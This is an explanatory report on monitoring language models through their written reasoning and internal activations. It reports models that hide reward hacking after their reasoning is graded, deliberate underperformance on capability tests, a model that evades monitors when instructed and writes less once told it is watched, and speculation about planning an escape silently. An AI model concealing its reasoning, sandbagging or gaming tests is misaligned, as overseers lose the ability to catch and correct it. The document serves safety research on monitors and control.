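Most language models are a stack of layers, and each token goes through the stack once. Each layer can use results from the current token and earlier ones, but only from the layers below it. If every step of a calculation depends on the step before, the number of layers therefore limits how many steps the model can do without writing something down. A written token goes back in at the bottom of the stack, and the model can continue from there. If a model had 100 layers and each could perform one step, a chain of 500 steps would have to go through written text at least four times.

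In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued for monitoring on the grounds that a model has to use its chain of thought as working memory when a task is hard enough, so a complicated plan to do harm should leave traces in the text. Models often reason in writing on easier tasks too, but they don't need to, and this tendency could disappear. The group, which included OpenAI's Pachocki and researchers from rival companies, called the opportunity for monitoring fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

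Training also encourages models to reason openly. OpenAI explains that reinforcement learning rewards a model for its final answer and normally doesn't grade its reasoning, so the model isn't penalised for writing that it intends to cheat. Training also favours text that helps the model reach the answer, so the written reasoning is usually related to how the model reached it.

### What the text leaves out

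A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers led by Yanda Chen showed that chains of thought are often unfaithful. They put hints in multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

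Copying a hinted answer takes almost no working memory, so the models could use the hint without writing about it. In 2025, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished reasoning that a model needs to compute its answer from reasoning that only rationalises the answer. The argument from working memory applies only to the first kind.

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), argue that a monitor does not need a model's written reasoning to be fully faithful. One incriminating sentence can be enough to show that the agent is cheating, even if the rest of the text poorly describes what the network did. Faithful reasoning can also be useless to a monitor, as in their example of a model that reasons honestly in French when the monitor does not understand French.

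### What happens when developers grade the reasoning

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) reported the first large experiment, which was also from OpenAI. A weaker model, GPT-4o, monitored a reasoning model that was learning to program and had discovered ways to pass tests without solving the problems. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought and 60% when it could see only the model's actions. The researchers then penalised the model for reasoning that the monitor flagged. This reduced cheating at first, but with enough of this training the model went on cheating and stopped mentioning it in its chain of thought.

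Developers therefore have a reason not to use the chain of thought as a training signal, even when it contains something they dislike. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, recommends that, other things being equal, developers avoid training the reasoning to "look nice".

Google has since published figures from a small training run in which the grader could see the model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes them from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent. The share of cheating that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If cheating itself also rose by 26%, then for every 100 cases at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were about 126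 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned, so unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, so grading with the reasoning visible probably caused the drop in mentions.

Smaller amounts of grading may do little damage. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some of its models during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not exclude effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough grading of this kind would reduce monitorability. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, judged in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have raised.

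Some developers of open-weight models deliberately grade the model's written reasoning during training. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* describes a developer that trained its model's chain of thought (CoT) heavily against a reward model, and warns that wider use of this practice could severely limit how far studies of CoT monitoring generalise. This is a problem for academic research, which relies on open-weight models because their full reasoning is available.

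### Measuring monitorability

To score a monitor, testers have to know what the agent actually did and why, and the why is harder to determine. Guan and colleagues built 13 evaluations, comprising 24 environments, that use three methods to find out.

An intervention evaluation changes one thing in the agent's situation and checks whether its behaviour changes. In one such evaluation, the agent answers cybersecurity questions after reading that it won't be deployed if it turns out to have advanced knowledge of the subject. If it scores lower than in runs without that message, the message must be the cause, and the monitor should find evidence of this in the reasoning. For example, one model wrote "So choose C to be wrong. Do it" in its reasoning.

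These evaluations are hard to score run by run. Suppose an agent picks a certain answer in 20 of 100 runs without a hint and in 80 of 100 runs with one. The hint accounts for about 60 of the 80, since about 20 would probably have happened anyway, but nobody can tell which 60. Guan and colleagues therefore compare whole groups of runs. They also tell the monitor in both groups that the agent received the hint, though this is true of only one group, so that the monitor's instructions don't reveal which group a run belongs to.

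Process evaluations use problems that can be solved in only a few ways. If a mathematics problem can be solved only with one of a few theorems and the agent gets it right, the monitor should be able to find the theorem in the agent's reasoning. Outcome-property evaluations use results that imply something about what the agent did. For example, an agent that passes every test on an impossible coding task must have tampered with something, and the monitor has to find signs of that decision.

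The score is g-mean², the measure of missed cases and false alarms described earlier. A monitor that catches 90% of bad cases and clears 95% of innocent ones scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. A monitor that guessed by coin toss would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so a score of 0.3 is only slightly better than chance.

Guan and colleagues rejected the more familiar F1 score because it depends on how often the agent misbehaves. F1 combines the share of bad cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A monitor that correctly classifies 99% of bad cases and 99% of innocent ones has an F1 of 0.99 if half the cases are bad, but only 0.66 if one in a hundred is. A better-behaved model would therefore look harder to monitor even if the monitor were just as accurate. The g-mean² is 0.98 in both situations. Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets and the scoring code in April 2026 (*Open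 Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*), so other developers can run the same tests.

### Longer reasoning and smaller models

In the December 2025 results, agents that reasoned longer were generally easier to monitor. A monitor that read only the reasoning did much better than one that saw only the agent's actions and final answers, and a monitor that saw everything usually did best. Monitorability was generally low when the monitor saw only actions or the reasoning was very short. It was also very low on one test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), though the models did well on most other tests.

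OpenAI's models tended to score higher than the three outside models it tested (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small version of DeepSeek R1). However, the monitor was OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking, which may be better at reading text from other OpenAI models.

Reinforcement learning did not seem to reduce monitorability in two large training runs that OpenAI followed. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI pointed out that it had studied only two runs, and that much larger ones could turn out differently.

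Model size affected monitorability more. OpenAI trained a family of models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and gave them the same reinforcement learning. A large model can do more computation inside the network for each token, so it needs less text to solve the same problem. A smaller model that reasons for longer can reach nearly the same results and is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run. OpenAI calls this price the monitorability tax. Suppose a large model solves 80% of a set of tasks, while a small one solves 78% at a fifth of the price per token but writes ten times as many tokens. Choosing the small model would double the bill and lose two percentage points of performance. The size of the tax is uncertain, because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the pattern.

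A developer can also make the written reasoning more useful for monitoring without changing the model. Giving a weak monitor more time to think helped it oversee a stronger agent, and helped more when it could read the agent's chain of thought. Another method is to ask the agent afterwards whether it did anything questionable and let the monitor read its reasoning about the question. This improved monitoring scores, especially for agents that had originally reasoned little. The reasoning was more informative than the agents' answers, which were less candid.

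### Control over the reasoning

Monitoring written reasoning depends on models not tailoring their reasoning to the monitor. Chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability measures one part of the ability to do this: how well a model follows instructions about what its reasoning contains. The main test, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks, each combining an ordinary problem with a rule about the reasoning. For example, the model may have to reason about genetics without using the word "chromosome", or write only in lowercase.

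In March 2026, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed rules for how to write its reasoning only 2.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for its final answers. Larger models had more control, but longer reasoning, harder problems and more reinforcement learning all reduced it. OpenAI wrote at the time that models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor, and began tracking how well models can control their reasoning with GPT-5.4.

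The good news was already incomplete, because nobody knew how well Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could control its reasoning. Cheng points out that the test didn't exist when the model came out, and that the model's control was very strong and, in October, still higher than any other model's.

OpenAI's rates then rose within two model generations. Because long reasoning is harder to control, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares reasoning of similar length. On texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the rule 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. In one example, the models had to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning discussing whether to follow the rule and then didn't, while Astra followed it from the first word and solved the problem. AISI's own test, reported in the same document,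 gave 93% for Astra and 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on AISI's December report, says that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content but struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI limits this finding to models given explicit instructions and gives no figure for how often models shape their reasoning in ordinary use.

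### Monitoring GPT-6 Astra

Controllability is a warning sign but doesn't measure monitoring directly. OpenAI also ran its monitorability evaluations on Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, and compared Astra's results with those for GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent.

| What the monitor sees | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Harder to monitor at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
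| Actions and answers only | Easier to monitor |
| Everything | Harder to monitor at most lengths |

The main reason was that Astra's reasoning was much shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same effort setting, and more often empty or nearly empty. On three of the environments, including the impossible coding tasks, the difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared long reasoning of equal length.

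In a set of health questions where the prompt included a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical justification. That leaves a monitor with little evidence of the opinion's influence. Astra also described some of its cheating in milder terms than GPT-5.6 Sol did. For instance, it wrote about ordinary reorganisation of code where Sol had written more openly about getting round a restriction. OpenAI doesn't take this as evidence of deliberate concealment, but considers it consistent with more motivated reasoning.

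The better result for actions is only partly encouraging. On some tests, Astra's final answers were more open about what had influenced them. But on another, Astra scored better because it hid a violation less skillfully than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and part of the remaining difference came from the monitor's mistakes about GPT-5.6 Sol.

When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it succeeded more often than its predecessor, mainly against monitors that read only its reasoning. But it could not hide the long reasoning that complex tasks require. In one test, Astra wrote much less reasoning after learning that a monitor would read it, even though nobody had asked it to hide anything.

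AISI also found the reasoning harder to read. Astra writes in a compressed style and uses more phrases whose meaning is unclear, though AISI could generally follow it. Outsiders usually see only a summary of the reasoning, and in AISI's long cybersecurity tests up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

OpenAI released Astra because its alignment tests suggested that the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security rules. But some of that evidence comes from monitors. In the simulated coding tasks described earlier, OpenAI's monitor raised 34 serious flags against Astra and 73 against GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra is harder to monitor, some of the difference could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. For this to explain the whole difference, the monitor's catch rate for Astra would have to be less than half its rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. That seems unlikely for conspicuous acts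 such as deleting data, but more plausible for subtle ones.

### How much models can do without writing

A CoT monitor can't read reasoning that a model does without writing it down. Researchers measure this no-CoT capability as a time horizon like METR's, but require the model to answer immediately. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026. GPT-5.5's no-CoT time horizon was about three minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly every year. Redwood suggests that companies track it as a lower bound on how much reasoning a model could do without a monitor seeing it.

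Astra was far above that trend. AISI measured 30.9 minutes for Astra on competition mathematics, against 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI said Astra's figure might be too high because Astra may have seen some of the problems or their solutions in training. According to 凤凰网科技, in its December report AISI put Astra at about 40 minutes and every model tested before it at about six minutes or less. These times estimate how long a strong competition student would need.

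*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) is an outside check that covers a wider range of tasks. It used 37 tests from *Think Fast*, an earlier study of the same ability, and estimated that Astra's time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. *Think Fast* had predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

The estimate is rough because the tests had become too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, and fitting the usual curve to the short-answer tests gave an estimate of two and a half hours. The post then added ten imaginary tests of two to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. When a commenter asked what evidence supported this assumption, the reply was that Astra already fails many much shorter puzzles, and that different versions of the assumption gave estimates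 between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours.

Astra's horizon also varied enormously between tasks. Among the tests that still gave usable results, it ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen number puzzles to 2.6 hours on a test of spotting sabotage from an agent's actions. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, Astra solved 55% without writing anything, compared with 1% for GPT-5.5. So a developer can't use the average alone to work out which harmful tasks Astra could plan silently.

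| Measurement | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of reasoning, OpenAI's test at 750–1,250 tokens | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Control of reasoning, AISI's test | – | 48% | 93% |
| No-CoT horizon, AISI's mathematics test | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| No-CoT horizon, mixed tasks | about 3 minutes | – | probably 15–40 minutes |

Commenters on the post disagreed about how bad this is. One argued that even four minutes of human thought is enough to wonder about escaping and pick a harmless-looking first step, and that an agent on a long task can repeat such thinking any number of times. Another thought that 15 to 60 minutes is too little to plan ambitious research or get past good monitors, provided the companies are competent, which the commenter doubted. The working-memory argument partly supports the second view, because a plan too complex to work out in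 one stretch of silent reasoning is one the agent has to carry forward in something it writes, though this could be a command or a note to itself rather than an explicit statement of intent.

### Do capability gains explain the decline?

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the decline to greater control over the reasoning on simpler tasks and to Astra's ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. On this account, Astra now writes out only the reasoning that is too hard for it to do internally. The same ability could also explain the greater control, because a model that can work out the answer internally doesn't need the text for the calculation and can fill it with whatever the instructions require. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that the increases in control and in no-CoT capability were correlated.

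Several results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Astra remained harder to monitor in two environments even when its reasoning was as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Its control over its reasoning also grew during reinforcement learning, the opposite of what the March study had found for earlier models. Its no-CoT horizon also grew faster than capability in general. METR's horizon for models that may reason freely doubles about every 3.6 months, which implies a 2.6-fold increase over the roughly five months between GPT-5.5 and Astra, while the no-CoT estimates rose at least fivefold. The two horizons were measured on different tasks, and the estimate for GPT-5.5 was very imprecise, but AISI's mathematics test shows a similar jump, nearly ninefold from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra.

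*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on LessWrong, praises OpenAI's frankness but argues that the company understates how much monitorability it has lost. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist was among those who asked developers in 2025 to report such changes.

Much of the argument concerns Astra's architecture. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, sends each token through some of the same layers several times before it writes anything. Looping a block of 50 layers four times would allow about as many sequential steps as 200 layers, so the model can do more computation between written words. Latent reasoning goes further by having the model pass its internal numbers back to itself instead of words, which may leave no readable reasoning at all. Guan and colleagues use their mediocre results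 from monitoring actions alone to estimate how much monitoring would then be possible.

Astra is reportedly a looped transformer. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture don't explain the increase in controllability, and fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* doubts that recurrent depth contributed so little to the decline.

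OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two positions. It separately examined how well models control their written reasoning (controllability) and how well they reason without writing (no-CoT capability). Lower perplexity in the base model and some architectural changes improved no-CoT capability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase controllability. Astra's architecture may therefore have helped it reason without text while having little effect on how well it controls the text it writes. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

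Developers will find it hard to avoid the link between lower perplexity and greater no-CoT capability, because the purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks every leading developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT horizons. If the relationship holds and the loss of OpenAI's models keeps falling as steeply as it has in 2026, their no-CoT capability should keep rising quickly whatever architecture the company chooses.

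What developers can do about the decline depends on its cause. They could abandon a looped architecture or change their training data, and OpenAI is investigating whether it can reverse the rise in controllability in future runs. But old tasks become easier for a model as it becomes more capable, and developers can't prevent that. For that part of the decline, they would have to accept the monitorability tax or find other evidence, such as the model's activations.

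### Training models to reason informatively

Training a model to please a monitor risks teaching it to hide things. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method, developed with Christos Louizos and David Krueger, that uses no monitor and no labelled examples of good or bad reasoning. They add a stage of post-training that rewards the model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. The measure is mutual information, which for a prompt X, a chain of thought C and an output Y is

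I(C; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | C, X)

H is entropy, the uncertainty about the output. Suppose that, given only the prompt, a model is equally likely to respond safely or unsafely, so the uncertainty is one bit. If reading the reasoning makes one of these responses 90% likely, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning has provided 0.53 bits of information. If the reasoning would look the same before either response, it provides no information about which will follow.

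The researchers first made three models' reasoning less informative by compressing it, training against a monitor, or training on artificial documents. The method then improved monitorability in these models. In models whose reasoning had not been degraded in these ways, the method helped monitors predict unsafe responses from the reasoning and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

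High mutual information doesn't guarantee an honest explanation. A model that stated its answer in the first line of its reasoning would score well without revealing why it chose that answer, as in the case of the patient's opinion. The reward also doesn't make a model write out steps it can do silently. The method therefore seems better suited to repairing reasoning that training has made vague than to offsetting the growth of no-CoT capability. Bakker and Anwar don't report results for a model like Astra.

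### What specialists expect

*Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), an AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues published before Astra appeared, combines a review of the research with interviews of 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities. It predicts that the foundations of monitoring, pre-release auditing and incident investigation will erode unless somebody intervenes. Taylor described oversight in the spring as "Not great, not terrible", which was a personal view and not that of AISI or the experts. In Taylor's view, developers could usually catch models that deliberately misbehaved, either through their reasoning or because the models admitted it, and could usually find hidden goals that a model was aware of having. But Taylor suspected that these successes came on "easy-mode", and that more capable models would be better at subverting oversight and would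 do work that people find harder to understand.

Specialists have since disagreed about how much of that easy period is left. OpenAI still considers monitoring a useful extra layer of protection for Astra, but says that one or two more declines of this size would soon leave it much less confident that its current systems could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. Tomek Korbak, the lead author of the 2025 paper, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend, according to the AI newsletter Transformer. In December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening in AISI's tests, some faster than AISI had expected in May.

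## Interpretability as a way to monitor a model

A monitor that reads text has nothing to read while GPT-6 Astra solves a problem without writing, but the network still computes activations for every token. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, has 80 layers that each output 8,192 numbers per token, which gives a monitor about 650,000 numbers to examine. The model already computes these numbers to produce its answer, so a developer can read them with little extra computation and before the answer appears.

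These numbers are hard to interpret because training sets the weights, and no engineer decided what any number would mean. In the field of interpretability, researchers try to work out what the numbers mean. AI companies already use the field's simplest tool, the probe, but its more ambitious methods are still mostly research.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose a developer wants to know when a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. Engineers first collect prompts and label each one as harmful or harmless. They run the prompts through the model and save the activations from one layer, often near the middle, as a list of numbers h. They then fit the formula

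p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The fitting program leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the harmful prompts and close to 0 for the others.

With only two activations, the result might be w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A prompt with h = (1.5, 0.2) gives w·h + b = 1.8 and a score of 0.86, while one with h = (0.4, 0.9) gives −1.1 and a score of 0.25. To set the threshold, the engineers score a new set of harmless prompts and choose the score that only 1% of them exceed. This sets the false positive rate at 1% for similar prompts.

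Training a probe therefore requires labelled examples, so someone must first name the property and find cases of it. The probe also works only if the model keeps representing the property in the same way, because w is a fixed direction in activation space and changes at right angles to it don't affect the probe's output.

A probe may also learn something other than what its makers intended. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on harmless prompts that sound alarming. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts, so they were partly detecting alarming language.

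### Probes in and near production

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as a request for medical advice. They trained the probes on activations from layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B, using examples written by GPT-4o, and tested them on other datasets, several of which contained real text. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model used as a monitor caught 55%. The probe used about a millionth of the compute of the larger language-model monitors.

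If 1,000 of a million conversations were high-stakes, that probe would catch 430 of them and raise nearly 10,000 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that it couldn't serve as the only monitor where a false alarm affects users directly. They propose using it to choose which cases a more expensive model should check, and they find that the combination does better than either method alone. The probe also improved significantly when they added as few as 32 examples from the setting where it would be used.

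Google DeepMind faced a different problem when it built probes to detect cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on much longer ones, including requests hidden among more than 900,000 tokens of ordinary code.

| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
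|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0% | 38.52% |
| Probe selected by Google DeepMind | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% |

The first probe missed nearly every long attack because it averaged scores over the whole prompt. If 100 harmful tokens each score +5 and 900,000 harmless ones each score −1, the average is still about −1. Taking the highest token score instead causes more false alarms as prompts get longer. If one harmless token in a million gets a very high score by chance, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, but a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. The selected probe averages scores over ten-token windows and takes the highest average, so a single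 odd token matters less and a short harmful passage still stands out.

This probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model monitor. Passing the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either monitor alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google DeepMind has since put probes informed by this work into the public versions of Gemini. The probes are still weak against determined attackers, since the selected probe missed 42% of the attacks that another model had disguised.

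*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects when a model is helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate language model, whose score the system combines with the probe's. In a month-long trial on real Anthropic traffic, run alongside normal service, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a language model on every exchange. People spent about 1,700 hours trying to defeat it and found one serious weakness, but no technique that worked on all eight test questions.

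Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's and the language model's mistakes were more independent of each other than those of two language models. This is some evidence that activations contain information that a text monitor misses, although the probe also produced more false alarms on harmless scientific questions.

### Probes for a model's own misconduct

The probes in Gemini and Claude screen for dangerous requests from users. As no-CoT capability grows, developers also need a way to tell when the model itself is cheating or deceiving someone. Some early results are impressive. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* cites probes that detected strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. AUROC, or AUC, is the chance that a monitor scores a random bad case higher than a random innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

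Labeled examples of scheming are much harder to get. Google DeepMind could ask security experts to write attack requests, but nobody has a large collection of cases in which a frontier model schemed on its own initiative. Researchers therefore train probes mostly on models that they have instructed or trained to misbehave, and hope that spontaneous scheming looks similar inside the network.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) points out that detecting deception with a probe also depends on the model representing its true goals as different from its stated behaviour, and on this conflict leaving a trace. A model that had come to treat a harmful act as right would have no such conflict for a probe to find.

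Cheating may be easier to detect than deception because automatic checks can often establish that it happened. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) tracked signs of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) while models from the Falcon, Llama and Qwen families wrote their answers. These signs matched an outside judge's verdicts on the outputs, but their timing and strength varied between families. A developer would therefore have to study each new model before relying on a pattern found in another.

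### Representational drift

Further training can change how a model represents a property, a change researchers call representational drift. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open-weight models, updated the models in various ways, and tested the unchanged probes again. Storing the weights less precisely to save memory lowered the probes' AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, did so in 43% to 54% of cases.

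A small fall in AUC can also hide a larger practical loss. For probes that detected harmful prompts, the median AUC fell by only 0.024 across all updates, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by ten percentage points.

Tsatsos's results look more reassuring. The study applied probes from four base models to two successors of each, one trained to chat and one trained on another model's written reasoning. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC on the main test changed by at most 0.027. If rotation were the only change, the old probe would keep a share of the separation equal to the cosine of the angle. At 35 degrees that share is 82%, so most unsafe prompts would still score above most safe ones.

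The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos used a set of prompts called XSTest for the main test. Duan used the same set for the most stable of four kinds of probe, which suffered a large drop in only 8% of cases, compared with 57% for Duan's probes for private information. How long a probe lasts therefore depends greatly on what it detects, and a developer can't assume that the other probes still work because one does.

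Drift matters most if the aim is to monitor a model throughout training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that probes on small models fell to nearly chance accuracy within 1,500 steps of further training. The models still contained the information but represented it differently. Dingeto ran the same text through the old and new versions and fit a formula that translated new activations into old ones, which restored the probes without any new labels. A similar method repaired all 111 failed probes on which Duan tried it. A developer could recalibrate its probes this way at every checkpoint, provided it saved the earlier checkpoints and tested the repaired probes.

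It is less clear how much reinforcement learning changes a model's representations. In a preliminary check, Tsatsos found that the available reinforcement learning checkpoints had barely changed from their base models, but frontier training runs are far larger. Taylor recommends measuring whether concepts shift during reinforcement learning and whether this makes good probes harder to build afterwards.

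The risk is greater if a developer uses a probe's score as a training signal, for much the same reason as with written reasoning. According to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training against a fixed probe doesn't work, but repeatedly refitting the probe during training made a model more honest, and probes could still detect the property afterwards. The result is encouraging, but it covers only properties the researchers already had labels for.

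### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

A sparse autoencoder tries to divide activations into meaningful parts without anyone naming the parts first. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and rewrites each set of activations as

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

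Training rewards an accurate reconstruction but penalises using many entries at once, so nearly all the f values are zero for any given token. Researchers call each entry a feature. To label one, they look at the passages that activate it most strongly, which might all be about, say, apologies or errors in computer code.

Circuit tracing follows how features affect one another from layer to layer. In Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They saw "Dallas" activate features for Texas, which then helped to produce "Austin". They confirmed this by replacing the Texas features with those of another state, which changed the answer to that state's capital. They estimated that the method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

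These methods have helped in audits. In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Sparse autoencoders helped, but so did searches of the training data, so the exercise doesn't show that interpretability was necessary. In the sandbagging game that AISI helped to run, investigators who could examine the activations still misjudged most of the models.

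Simpler methods have often matched or beaten sparse autoencoders when researchers already know which property they want to detect. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent better than classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The team therefore reduced its work on autoencoders. The result is not very surprising, because a probe can use all the activations, while an autoencoder discards whatever its dictionary doesn't capture.

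*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes further problems. Some dictionary entries never activate, and training the same autoencoder twice can produce different features. An autoencoder can also reproduce the activations accurately without capturing how the model computes them. Training the tools needed for circuit tracing can take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with 9 billion parameters, which is far smaller than a frontier model.

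Even a careful explanation of a tiny network can be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers in 2023 explained how small networks had learned to solve a type of algebra problem. In 2024 a second group found that explanation incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third group showed that both explanations had left something out. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend that an auditor who finds no mechanism for deception report which parts of the network the search covered, rather than conclude that no such mechanism exists.

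### Internal progress before a visible jump

The best evidence that interpretability could give early warning of a new ability comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained very small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 plus 50 is 150, so the answer is 37. They trained the networks on only some of the possible sums and tested them on the rest.

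The network grokked: its test accuracy jumped long after it had memorised the training sums. By taking the trained network apart, the researchers found that it had learned to treat addition as rotation, much as five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. It represented each number a as an angle, using cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), and combined two angles with the identity

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb)

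The model then gave each possible answer c a score based on cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. It used a few values of ω at once, so no wrong answer scored highly on all of them.

Once the researchers knew which values of ω mattered, they could return to earlier checkpoints and measure how much the network relied on them. For one measure, they removed the waves with those values from the network's output and recorded how much worse the network did on the training sums.

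| Phase | Training sums | Test sums | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Accuracy rises quickly | Poor | The network stores individual answers |
| Circuit formation | Nearly perfect | Still poor | The rotation method strengthens steadily |
| Cleanup | Nearly perfect | Accuracy jumps | The stored answers fade |

In the main experiment, the middle phase lasted about 8,000 passes through the training data. Test accuracy barely improved during that time, but the internal measures already showed the general method forming.

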